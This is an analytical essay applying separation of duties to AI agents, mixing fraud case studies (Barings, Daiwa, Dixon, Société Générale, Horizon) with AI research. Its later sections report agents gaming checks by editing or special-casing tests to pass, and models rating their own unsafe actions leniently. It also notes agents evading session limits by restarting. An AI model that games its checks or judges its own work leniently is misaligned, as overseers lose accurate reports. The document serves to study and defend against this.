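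The same three agents could also work under a coordinator, a fourth program that hands out tasks and collects the results. The coordinator has no access to the payment system, so its row in the matrix is empty. The other rows are unchanged, and the design passes the pair-by-pair check. But if the coordinator can rewrite the other agents' instructions and choose what evidence they see, it can tell the finder to clear a payment, the fixer to leave it alone and the checker to accept the result. If the agents comply, the coordinator has in effect performed all three duties.

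Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem. To find out whether the user O'Hara could read a file, an administrator must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. The same reasoning applies to commands. An actor's effective permissions are its own permissions plus the effective permissions of every agent it can command. The coordinated design fails the check when the analyst uses effective permissions.

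| Design | Serious pairs held by one actor | Fewest actors who can complete the six functions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7 | 1 |
| Three separate agents | 0 | 3 |
| Three agents under a coordinator, direct permissions only | 0 | 3 |
| Three agents under a coordinator, effective permissions | 7 | 1 |

The coordinator can also cause this collapse by accident. If it misreads an invoice and tells all three agents that the payment is routine, its mistake can pass through every step.

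A coordinator has less power than this if it can only send the checker a case number, and the checker has fixed instructions, gathers its own evidence and can refuse. Even then, the coordinator may get a bad repair accepted by resubmitting it. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad repair 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a coordinator that submits it up to ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. AI models do give different rulings on the same case. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) asked three models to rule on the same proposed actions five times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and repeated runs agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time. A refusal should therefore be final or go to a person.

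Measurements on coding assistants show that adding agents does not always add checks. Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest groups of participants that could bring about each outcome. In OpenAI's Codex, 279 of the 597 outcomes possible in the approval modes needed a reviewer as well as the assistant. In full-access mode the assistant could bring about all 599 alone, so the mode's main effect was to remove the reviewer. When the assistant created further agents, each had the same powers as the original, so more agents could act alone but no more had to act together.

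Adding a required reviewer had the opposite effect. Turning on an AI reviewer in the most permissive mode of Google's Gemini CLI raised the average number of participants needed from 1.01 to 1.99, and the assistant could still achieve the same outcomes. But reviewers can also have too much access. The AI reviewer in one Codex mode could cause 134 outcomes by itself. The company's checker would have the same flaw if it kept write access to the payment system to run its tests.

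### Shared accounts, delegation and conflicts during one run

Separate agents can also become one actor in practice if they share an account. Suppose the finder, fixer and checker all log in to the payment system through one service account (an account for software instead of a person). A table of agents lists three actors, but the account has the combined permissions of all three, so any agent can do the others' work. The company also cannot tell from the log which agent acted on payment 23, so it cannot enforce object-based or history-based rules. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore requires systems to recognise each agent as a separate actor, and rejects service accounts with broad access. The opposite mistake is to give one agent three accounts, which a check that looked only at accounts would miss.

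*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes some designs in which an intermediary program holds the credentials so that the agents never handle them. This makes credentials harder for an agent to leak or misuse. But if the intermediary uses a single account for every agent, it has to tell the agents apart and apply the conflict matrix itself.

Delegation can create conflicts after the analyst has approved the table. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without constraints, from delegation with conditions, an expiry date or a limit on how many times agents may pass it on. These limits reduce the danger but do not necessarily keep conflicting functions apart. If agents may pass a permission on only once, the fixer can still give its repair permission to the checker. Even if that permission has an expiry date, the checker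 can repair a payment on Monday and verify it on Tuesday.

*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that can extend themselves, lets agents grant permissions to their children but bars every agent from granting permissions to itself. Developers can also choose to have one agent build a program and another run it without being able to change it. A ban on self-grants would not by itself stop a parent agent from directing two children with conflicting permissions.

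Some conflicts exist only while a job is running. If the checker is out of service, the coordinator might assign verification to the finder for one incident and take it back afterwards. A monthly review of permissions would miss the conflict. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the classic rules do not cover everything agents can do in a run. Dynamic separation limits the roles an actor activates in one session. Chinese Wall rules limit access to data, for example by stopping a consultant who has seen one client's files from opening a competitor's. Neither restricts combinations of actions across different tools, or permissions that pass through several agents.

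The *Bounded Agents* design keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. In the payments example, that history would have to follow the incident from one session to the next, or the agent could evade the restriction by restarting. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls for checking each data access anew against the agent's effective authority in that workflow, and for keeping a single record of every delegation and access. A policy gate, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action, could make these checks.

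### Whether two actors judge independently

A company could solve all these problems and still have two agents that make the same mistakes, for instance because they share a model, as KPMG warns. Requiring two keys protects against a deception only if it does not fool both key holders. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "least common mechanism" is more relevant to this problem. They advise designers to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, partly because a mistake in it can harm all of them.

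Counting participants does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate participant, regardless of independence or diligence, so a manager who approves everything adds as much separation as a careful auditor. They acknowledge that human approvers accept most permission prompts.

A conflict matrix is the same whether the finder and the checker make unrelated errors or always miss the same bad payments. Suppose each would miss one bad payment in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one bad payment in 100 will get past both. If they always miss the same payments, the checker adds nothing and one in ten will still get through.

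## Frauds and failures where duties were combined

The conflict matrix is based on reasoning about what someone with two functions could do, and five well-documented cases add evidence of what people and organisations did. At Barings, Daiwa and the city of Dixon, one employee held the conflicting duties. At Société Générale, the duties were formally separate, but the checkers relied on what the trader told them. In the Post Office's Horizon scandal, a company held the conflicting duties, and nobody there was stealing.

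| Case | Duties that met | Harm | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1992–95 | Trading, settling the trades and answering questions about them | £927 million | Managers demanded details that the trader could not supply |
| Daiwa, 1984–95 | Trading and custody of securities | $1.1 billion | The trader confessed |
| Dixon, 1990–2012 | Moving money, keeping the books and receiving the bank statements | More than $53 million | A colleague covered an absence |
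| Société Générale, 2005–08 | Trading and, in practice, explaining away the alerts | €4.9 billion | The bank asked the supposed counterparty |
| Horizon, 1999–2015 | Finding faults, altering branch accounts and vouching for the system | More than 900 convictions | Branch operators sued |

### Barings

Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of the Singapore subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank. The subsidiary was supposed to profit from small price differences between the futures exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, which carries little risk because a purchase on one exchange offsets a sale on the other. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, he controlled both the trading and the back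 office that processed the trades. He could therefore change the number and details of his own transactions after making them.

Leeson hid the losing trades in account 88888, which existed for correcting errors. Staff hold a mistaken trade in such an account until somebody works out what went wrong and reverses it. Because Leeson ran both offices, he could decide which trades went into the account and how long they stayed. According to a report on the collapse that The Independent quoted, he told staff to shred one copy of the account's statements and give him the other.

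Leeson has said that he first used the account to cover a colleague's mistake worth about £20,000. But Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson* quotes Singapore's investigators as finding that the positions in the account, which he opened in July 1992, were large from the start.

The UK Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that the hidden losses had passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994 (Hansard, 1995). They stood at £827 million after the bank collapsed in February 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing out Leeson's positions.

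Other people had chances to notice. Barings' London office sent Singapore the money to fund the losses without independently checking the requests. Its managers believed they were lending clients more than £300 million to trade, although those clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange complained about a $100 million shortfall in account 88888. The Independent reported that the exchange thought it unacceptable that Barings could not explain the shortfall in Leeson's absence. The Independent also found in the inquiry papers that when managers finally wanted the Singapore position reconciled, they gave the job to the regional operations director and Leeson himself.

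The scheme ended when Leeson's immediate superior asked for full details of his activities. According to Warner and Boggan in *Baring the City breaking the bank*, Leeson left the office, promising to return within the hour, and never came back. His colleagues then found the account.

Taking the back office away from Leeson would probably have made the most difference. Barings' internal auditors recommended this in 1994, but managers did not do it. The Reserve Bank of Australia judges that the loss at the end of 1994 might not have brought down Barings, which had recorded capital of about £350 million. An independent head of settlement who started that autumn would have had several months to ask about the account before the losses became too large for the bank to survive.

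This person might not have asked. Some information about account 88888 reached London, but nobody analysed it. Outside auditors also missed the problem. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003) summarises a High Court ruling that the subsidiary's auditors for 1992 and 1993 were negligent, although the court reduced the damages because the company was partly to blame. The 1994 auditor, a different firm, considered the controls satisfactory.

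### Daiwa

Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank. In its notice of charges, the Federal Reserve (1995) alleged that he also headed the department that held securities for the bank and its customers. When he lost money trading, he sold securities from those accounts to cover the loss. He used his influence over the branch's back office to falsify its records and hide both the trades and the sales. The allegations rest largely on a confession Iguchi sent to Daiwa's president, and he later pleaded guilty. He had lost about $1.1 billion over 11 years.

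Iguchi's two jobs correspond to the repair function's most dangerous pairings in the matrix. His trading caused the losses, and his custody job gave him both the money to cover them and the records to hide them. Customers had no reason to complain while their statements still listed the bonds.

The regulators had noticed the conflict and criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again a year later. Branch officials then led them to believe that Iguchi no longer ran both trading and custody. Ricki Helfer, who chaired the agency that insures US bank deposits, told Congress in *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995) that the branch's managers had notified the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated the two operations, while the branch continued to operate without the separation. The Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995) reported that Alan Greenspan,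 then chairman of the Federal Reserve, admitted that examiners had missed some clues. They had objected to the dual role without considering that Iguchi might already be using it to cover up the misuse of customers' funds.

An examiner who asked for the branch's conflict matrix in 1994 would presumably have received one that showed no conflicts. The stated powers of OpenCode's planning mode also differed from its real ones, although nobody there intended to deceive.

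Moving custody to another manager would have stopped Iguchi from selling the bonds himself. Confirming the holdings directly with the outside institution that kept them might have worked even without a reorganisation. A Japanese court that later heard a claim against Daiwa's directors did not fault them over the separation of front and back office, but it found gross negligence in how the bank confirmed that the Treasury securities were still there.

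Helfer also stressed the importance of staff holidays. US regulators encourage banks to make staff take two uninterrupted weeks away, because someone hiding a fraud usually has to be present to manipulate the records. Examiners had criticised Daiwa's separate US trust company several times for ignoring this policy. According to Time's *A Blown Billion*, Iguchi took few holidays and returned after several days.

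Of the five cases, Daiwa also shows the limits of separation most clearly. Senior managers learned of the losses in July 1995 and hid them from US authorities for almost two months. *Daiwa Trader Enters Guilty Plea, Implicates Bosses* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported that Iguchi, in his guilty plea, accused at least two managers of urging him to continue the cover-up, which the bank denied. A separate head of custody would have been little use during that time if that person had followed the managers' orders.

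### Dixon

Rita Crundwell was the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012), she admitted stealing more than $53 million from the city.

Her method needed no financial skill. In 1990 she opened a bank account with an official-sounding name that listed the city as a holder, but she alone used it. She moved city money into a genuine account for capital projects, wrote cheques from that account to "Treasurer", and deposited them in the secret one. To explain the payments, she made more than 150 fake invoices from the State of Illinois. When the city ran short, she told the council that the state was late paying its share of taxes. She spent much of the money on breeding show horses.

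Crundwell therefore had custody of the money, kept the books and explained the shortfalls. She also collected the city's mail, which included the bank statements. In the autumn of 2011 she took a long leave, and the city clerk, filling in for her, asked the bank for the statements of all the city's accounts. One statement was for an account the clerk had never heard of. The clerk told the mayor, who went to the FBI.

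The easiest useful separation would have been to send the bank statements to someone else. The clerk did not suspect Crundwell when asking for them and needed no training in fraud. For more than 20 years, nobody but Crundwell had looked at a complete list of the accounts.

Outside accounting firms audited Dixon's books each year, and its bank could see where the cheques went. The city sued them, and they settled for $40 million, about $36 million of it from one accounting firm, according to the ABA Journal's *Bank and accountants to pay $40M settlement in city embezzlement case*. A settlement does not establish fault, but the audits, which relied largely on documents that Crundwell supplied, failed to expose the theft.

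### Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel worked at the French bank Société Générale, first in the office that supports traders and from 2005 as a trader. His assigned job resembled Leeson's, and like Leeson he instead bet on the direction of the market. He hid the bets by entering fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. By January 2008 his real positions came to about €50 billion, more than the bank was worth. Closing them cost the bank €4.9 billion.

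Departments that Kerviel did not control confirmed his trades, monitored risk and checked the accounts, and their systems raised more than 70 alerts about his activity. The bank's internal inspectors reported in May 2008 that the controllers had generally followed their procedures. When the controllers asked Kerviel about an odd trade, he gave an explanation, sometimes with a forged email, and they rarely checked whether it was true.

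He often said that he had made a mistake and would correct it. He then cancelled the fictitious trade and entered another of a kind that the same control did not cover. The alert disappeared with the entry that had triggered it, and the controllers could reasonably record the problem as solved. The agent in the payments example would do the same if it repaired a setting and treated the end of the alert as proof that the harm was undone.

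Moving duties between departments would have changed little, since the bank had already divided them. The controllers needed evidence that did not depend on Kerviel. They found it in January 2008, when risk calculations showed an implausibly large exposure to a small broker. Kerviel said the real counterparty was a large bank, but that bank did not recognise the trades when staff asked about them, and the fraud came to light within days.

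French courts convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and misuse of the bank's computers. In 2016, the Versailles appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's weak controls had contributed to the loss.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, a branch accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. Subpostmasters, who run branches as independent businesspeople, had to repay any shortfall they caused, and Horizon determined whether there was one. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences based on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

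Some of the shortfalls never existed. Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert and alter transactions in those accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had repeatedly denied.

Fujitsu therefore held most of the seven functions. Its engineers detected faults, judged which branches they affected and repaired the software and the data. Fujitsu also kept the record of known faults, and one of its engineers gave evidence supporting Horizon in prosecutions. The Post Office also combined roles, as it was the supposed victim of the thefts, the investigator, the prosecutor and the party that collected the money.

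These roles interfered with each other in 2010, when a fault showed dozens of branches a balanced account although the central system recorded a discrepancy. Notes of a meeting between Fujitsu and the Post Office listed possible repairs, including changing a branch's figures remotely. According to the notes, this could raise questions about tampering. The people choosing the repair therefore had to consider how it would affect confidence in a system they were defending in court.

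No clerk was stealing, and the staff involved had ordinary reasons other than greed to trust the system, such as a contract to keep and years of earlier statements that it worked. Some knew about individual faults but still regarded the system as reliable overall. The consequences were still worse than in any of the four frauds. The government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation, and the public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Parliament overturned most of the convictions by statute in 2024.

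The most valuable separation would have been to have an independent expert review Fujitsu's fault records before each prosecution. Even a modest review could have established whether a known fault had affected the branch. The subpostmasters had to prove that the system was wrong without access to the evidence, and English courts made this harder by presuming that a computer works correctly unless shown otherwise.

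Horizon also weakens the assumption that a supplier's complaint will quickly reveal a wrongly reversed payment. Subpostmasters complained for years, but the Post Office checked their complaints against Horizon's records, the records in dispute, and disbelieved them. A complaint exposes an agent's error only if the person who receives it can check it against something other than the agent's own records.

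### The fraud examiners' survey

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years, which gives a better picture of ordinary fraud than five famous cases can. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers in 143 countries and territories. Investigators examined them between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

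ACFE asked for the main control weakness behind each fraud:

| Main weakness | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No internal controls | 33% |
| Someone overrode existing controls | 19% |
| No management review | 18% |
| Poor tone at the top | 7% |
| Unqualified people in oversight roles | 7% |
| No independent checks or audits | 4% |
| Other answers | 12% |

Missing and overridden controls together account for just over half the cases. The survey has no category for combined duties, although this figure is often taken as support for SoD. A case of combined duties could fall under missing controls, missing review or missing independent checks, depending on the investigator's judgment. The 19% of cases in which someone overrode a control indicate a different problem, since a company can divide duties properly on paper and still have a manager who ignores the division.

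Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit (15%). Management review found 13% and account reconciliation 5%. Automated monitoring of transactions or data found 3%, and external audit 2%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their reports exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers and vendors supplied much of the rest.

These figures matter for a company that replaces a team with an agent, because team members see each other's work and some of them report what they see. If an agent handles a finding alone, the company loses those witnesses as well as the formal checks. Customers and suppliers can still report what they see, but they know only about their own transactions.

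The investigators also reported that 84% of the culprits displayed at least one behavioural warning sign. The most common, at 39%, was living beyond their means, as Crundwell did with her horses, while 12% were unwilling to share duties or had other "control issues". An AI agent has no personal spending to notice and works alone by design, so colleagues lose these signals too.

ACFE compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls. Where staff had to rotate jobs or take holidays, the median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 elsewhere, and frauds lasted 8 months instead of 12. Proactive data monitoring was associated with a median loss of $70,000 instead of $150,000. This is encouraging for companies that want AI agents to detect problems, regardless of who fixes them.

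However, a code of conduct was also associated with a 50% lower median loss. The document itself is unlikely to have prevented so much theft. Organisations with a code are probably better run and have other controls as well. This may also explain part of the apparent benefit of holidays and data monitoring, because ACFE did not separate the effects of individual controls.

The sample also under-represents small frauds, because ACFE asked each respondent for the largest fraud they had investigated in the period. ACFE kept only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, which excludes frauds that nobody found or solved. If combined duties make concealment easy, some of the most successful frauds that relied on them will be missing. The data also excludes honest mistakes, since fraud requires intent, but mistakes are the more obvious risk from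 an AI agent.

The survey's most important omission is a comparison with organisations that suffered no fraud. Suppose that 60 of every 100 victims had let one person hold conflicting duties. If 60 of every 100 other organisations had done so too, combining duties would not have raised the risk of fraud. The survey's results would be the same if only 20 of every 100 other organisations had combined them.

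### Collusion and selection

The five cases have the same problem to a greater degree, because they are famous for having failed. Thousands of small offices let one person handle both the money and the books, and most never suffer a $53 million loss. The cases are good evidence of how concealment works when duties are combined, but not of how often it happens, so a company cannot use them to calculate whether separating its agents is worth the delay.

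Collusion also weakens the case for separation, because dividing duties evidently does not stop people from cooperating. Two or more people took part in 49% of the frauds in ACFE's sample. The median loss rose from $55,000 with one culprit to $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more.

The 49% could be a sign that separation works, since preventing many frauds by single employees would leave a larger share that needed a partner. ACFE's data cannot settle this either, because they exclude prevented frauds. Larger schemes may also attract more participants, so the cooperation itself may not cause the higher losses.

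Separation of duties deters fraud in large part because recruiting an accomplice is risky. That risk may not exist for AI agents, since two agents can fail together without agreeing to, if each accepts the other's mistake as correct.

### Motive

The main objection to applying separation of duties to AI is that the rule guards against human motives such as greed and fear. An AI agent has no bank account or career, so if those motives drove these cases, the evidence from them should not carry over to AI agents.

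Leeson's shredding, Iguchi's false records and Crundwell's fake invoices were deliberate, and an agent with no reason to deceive would not do such things. But even people's motives can be more complicated than greed, and the British inquiry into Barings could not determine Leeson's. These cases cannot show whether AI models ever hide their mistakes, or under what conditions. Answering that requires experiments on the models.

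But much of the damage in the five cases did not depend on the culprit's motives. Société Générale's controllers gained nothing from Kerviel's trades, yet they closed one alert after another because they accepted his explanations. Barings' managers in London were not stealing when they sent the money. At Fujitsu and the Post Office, people who believed in a system judged complaints against it. Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 and more recent incidents with AI agents also involved software operating without malicious intent.

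A detect-and-repair agent is in some ways closer to those controllers than to Kerviel. It reviews odd payments and decides whether to close each case but, unlike the controllers, it also produces the explanation. Clearing the $14,800 duplicate took only an unnoticed error and the agent's power to close its own exceptions.

People can also commit fraud through an agent that has no motive of its own. A dishonest employee who can edit the agent's instructions gains all of its powers at once, whereas Leeson had to run both the front and back offices. A dishonest supplier can deliberately send a duplicate invoice and hope that the agent accepts it.

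If an agent has no motive to conceal, a company can rely on weaker safeguards than it would need against a thief. A reviewer who picks 10 of the 37 cleared payments at random has a 27% chance of including the duplicate. That chance is the same wherever the agent's error falls, and the agent will not destroy records before the review. Leeson would have tried to steer the reviewer away from account 88888. The absence of motive is therefore a good argument for replacing full separation with independent review afterwards, but that review is still needed because an honest agent cannot report an error it has not noticed.

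### Better logs

Another reply is that an agent leaves a more complete record than a clerk. A company can log every file the agent opens and every change it makes, and store the log where the agent cannot alter it. Nobody had such a record of Crundwell's work. A second system could review all 37 cleared payments overnight, while a human auditor would have time for only a few.

This makes independent review much easier. In the payments example, the log would show that the agent read the invoice, the contract and the supplier's record before clearing the duplicate, but never opened the previous month's payments. A reviewer who noticed that gap could find the error in minutes.

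Somebody still has to review the records, however. Barings' London office had some information about account 88888, Société Générale had its alerts, and Fujitsu had its own records of Horizon's faults. None of them had a person with the independence, time and authority to act on that information. If the company asks the agent to summarise its own logs for the manager, it recreates the arrangement in Dixon, where the council learned about the city's finances from Crundwell.

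Like the agent, a log cannot prove that the goods arrived. The decisive evidence in Dixon and at Société Générale came from an institution outside the culprit's control, as it would have in any sound check of Daiwa's bonds. For the 37 payments, the equivalent would be the suppliers' statements of account.

An agent never takes a holiday either, but a company could create the same absence by handing the agent's whole queue, including closed cases and detection rules, to a different actor for two weeks and checking what that actor finds. The clerk in Dixon found the fraud without special skill, by looking at the accounts afresh. A new session of the same model would also look afresh, but it might accept the old explanations just as readily.

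## Experiments on AI models that judge their own work

AI models tend to judge work they have just done more leniently than the same work shown to them afresh. This happens even without a motive to be lenient, and a company can avoid most of it by using a fresh context, which is a new session of the model that sees the work but not the conversation that produced it. A fresh context does not solve a separate problem, measured in coding agents, where an agent that has to make a check pass sometimes changes the check itself.

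### Self-attribution bias

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the model rated an action in the same response that produced it, and sometimes one turn later. For comparison, the model also rated the identical action in a fresh context, where the action appeared in the user's message. Models often gave better ratings when the conversation implied that the action was their own, which Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias.

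The researchers used four main sets of coding and tool-use tasks. One came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a patch works. In another, comments planted in the code urged the model to write something insecure, and the researchers kept only the patches in which it complied. A third contained 200 prewritten computer-use situations, many of them phishing emails. In the last, an email assistant under pressure could leak confidential documents.

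For the bug fixes, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Perfect ratings score 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In a fresh context the AUROC was 0.99, so the ratings put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order. It fell to 0.92 (about 8 wrong pairs in 100) when the model rated its own patch a turn later, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when it did so in the same response. The bias raised ratings of failing patches more than ratings of working ones.

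The effect was larger in some of the safety tests. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared in its own earlier turn. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals towards greater caution were five to ten times rarer.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the insecure patches and found no consistent change in its bias. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written a patch also made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the researchers labelled the same patch as the model's own, as another model's or not at all. A company that wants an impartial review therefore gains more from starting a new session than from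 hiding the author's name.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also found that labels have a small effect. When told that Claude had produced records of unacceptable behaviour, Mythos 5.1 graded them more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias of this kind. But the test varied only the stated author, so it does not show whether the larger bias from the structure of the conversation persists in newer models.

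A company could easily miss that larger bias when it tests an agent. Khullar and colleagues also had a model rate another model's patches, which the conversation presented as the rating model's own work, and the AUROC stayed at 0.99. If the company tests its repair agent on several hundred past payments with known answers, the agent will be judging other people's decisions. It could score very well and still be too lenient with its own decisions in service. The pattern did not hold in every case, however, because some models also rated the prewritten computer-use actions more leniently when the conversation presented the actions as theirs.

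Developers have a practical reason to ask for a review in the same conversation. A follow-up question takes less computation than a new session, which would have to process all the text again.

The experiments used short tasks, in which the model rated a patch or an action rather than the result of a job with hundreds of steps. A long job might weaken the bias, because agent software often summarises the older parts of a conversation and the decision may no longer appear as the agent's own turn. It might instead strengthen the bias if the summary lists the decision as settled. Khullar and colleagues did not test either possibility, and newer models have since surpassed all the ones they studied.

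### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related weakness in older models by planting the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model then continued. A model that corrected the user but not itself must have known enough to fix the error.

Tsui defined the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is the model's own:

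blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28.4% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 64.5%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

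Appending the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. This suggests that the models could often correct themselves but did not do so unprompted. The repair agent might similarly catch some slips if instructed to stop and reconsider. But Tsui measured whether models corrected errors without being asked to review them. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating and still found a bias, so a reminder to double-check is not a substitute for a fresh context.

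Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. In the conversation datasets commonly used to train models without extended reasoning, the typical example contains no phrase such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such phrases in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Current models have usually had much more training in reasoning, so their blind spot for simple errors is probably smaller than the 2025 average.

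Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical cause. Their theory describes how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or fades as the model continues to write, and summarises this in a number, ρ. The blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, so that errors do not fade. A word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its strength κ, a number from 0 to 1, meets this condition:

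κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

But the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever ρ is 1 or more, so almost any word should remove the blind spot in every case where it exists. This does not fit Tsui's finding that "But" and "However" worked less well than "Wait". Tsui's explanation has better support, because changing the training data did change the blind spot.

Errors that models make naturally are harder to fix than planted ones. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the others.

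This result seems to conflict with the AUROC of 0.99, which also involved patches the models had written themselves. But the tasks differ, and Khullar and colleagues had the models write each patch in a single attempt, so many of the failing patches may have contained faults that were obvious on a second look. Tsui's figures are probably the better guide to subtle mistakes, which often go uncorrected even though a fresh context removes the bias.

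### A second look at the 37 payments

In the payments example, suppose the company asks the agent how confident it is about each of the 37 payments it cleared, including the $14,800 duplicate, and a manager opens the three files with the lowest ratings. With an AUROC of 0.99, an average of 0.36 sound payments would be rated lower than the duplicate (36 × 0.01), so the manager would usually open the duplicate first. With an AUROC of 0.89, an average of about four would be rated lower (36 × 0.11), and the manager could easily miss it.

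These figures come from software patches and are probably too optimistic for this payment, because its paperwork would look sound to a new session and perhaps to a different model too. The reviewing session therefore also needs the previous month's payments. The company should leave out the agent's conversation because it is the source of the bias.

When the agent rates its confidence also matters. If it clears a payment and rates its confidence in the same response, it does so under the condition that gave the lowest AUROC. The company could instead collect the 37 decisions and present each one later as a proposal, without saying whether anyone has already accepted it. This takes more computing time but need not delay restoring the control.

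### Agents that change the check

A coding agent usually runs tests to show that its work is correct, much as the repair agent makes a test payment. If the coding agent can edit the tests, it can make them pass without fixing the fault.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents exploited tests instead of meeting the written specification, by giving them tests that contradicted it. The instructions told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw. An agent could pass only by altering the tests or by writing code that gave the expected answers in the tested cases without meeting the specification. On tasks from large software projects, with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

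These rates depend heavily on the task. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from large projects when only one expected result was wrong, but 2.9% of short programming puzzles with the same kind of flaw. Letting agents resubmit after a failure made the problem worse, raising the average rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38% across all the models. A repair agent that keeps trying until its alert clears works in a similar loop.

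Researchers have since tested newer models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, reports how often the model cheated on impossible coding problems, with and without an instruction not to. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of shortcuts in tasks that require tools. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues audited successful attempts at existing benchmarks and counted those in which the agent had deliberately exploited the test.

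| Measurement | What it counts | Rates by model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, contradictory tests in large projects | Tasks passed by altering or special-casing tests | GPT-5 54%; Claude Opus 4.1 50%; o3 49% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Problems on which the model cheated, without and with an instruction not to | Claude Opus 4.6 45.0% and 37.5%; Claude Mythos Preview 37.5% and 20.0% |
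| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Shortcuts of several kinds | DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%; GPT-4o 0.9%; Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 0% |
| Luo and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Passed tasks with a confirmed exploit, mostly looking up the reference answer | Claude Opus 4.7 24%; Claude Fable 5 73%; Claude Fable 5.1 11%; GPT-5.1 2%; GPT-5.6 Sol 68%; GPT-6 Astra 0% |

The rows are not comparable because they use different tasks and count different things. Even within the last row, the models had different software and different access to the answers, so Luo and colleagues do not attribute the sharp fall in the two newest models to better alignment. They did check whether Fable 5.1 looked better only because it passed fewer of the exploitable tasks. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rates were still 67% and 11%, so passing fewer tasks does not explain most of the fall.

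*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's rate of exploiting them in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A company would therefore have to test its repair agent on the company's own controls, because a low rate on a different test is weak evidence of how the agent would behave there.

### What agents do in ordinary work

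Experiments with impossible tasks overstate the danger in everyday use, because agents can pass only by cheating. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of ordinary programming. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. None of the agents marked a test to be skipped, and their versions of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

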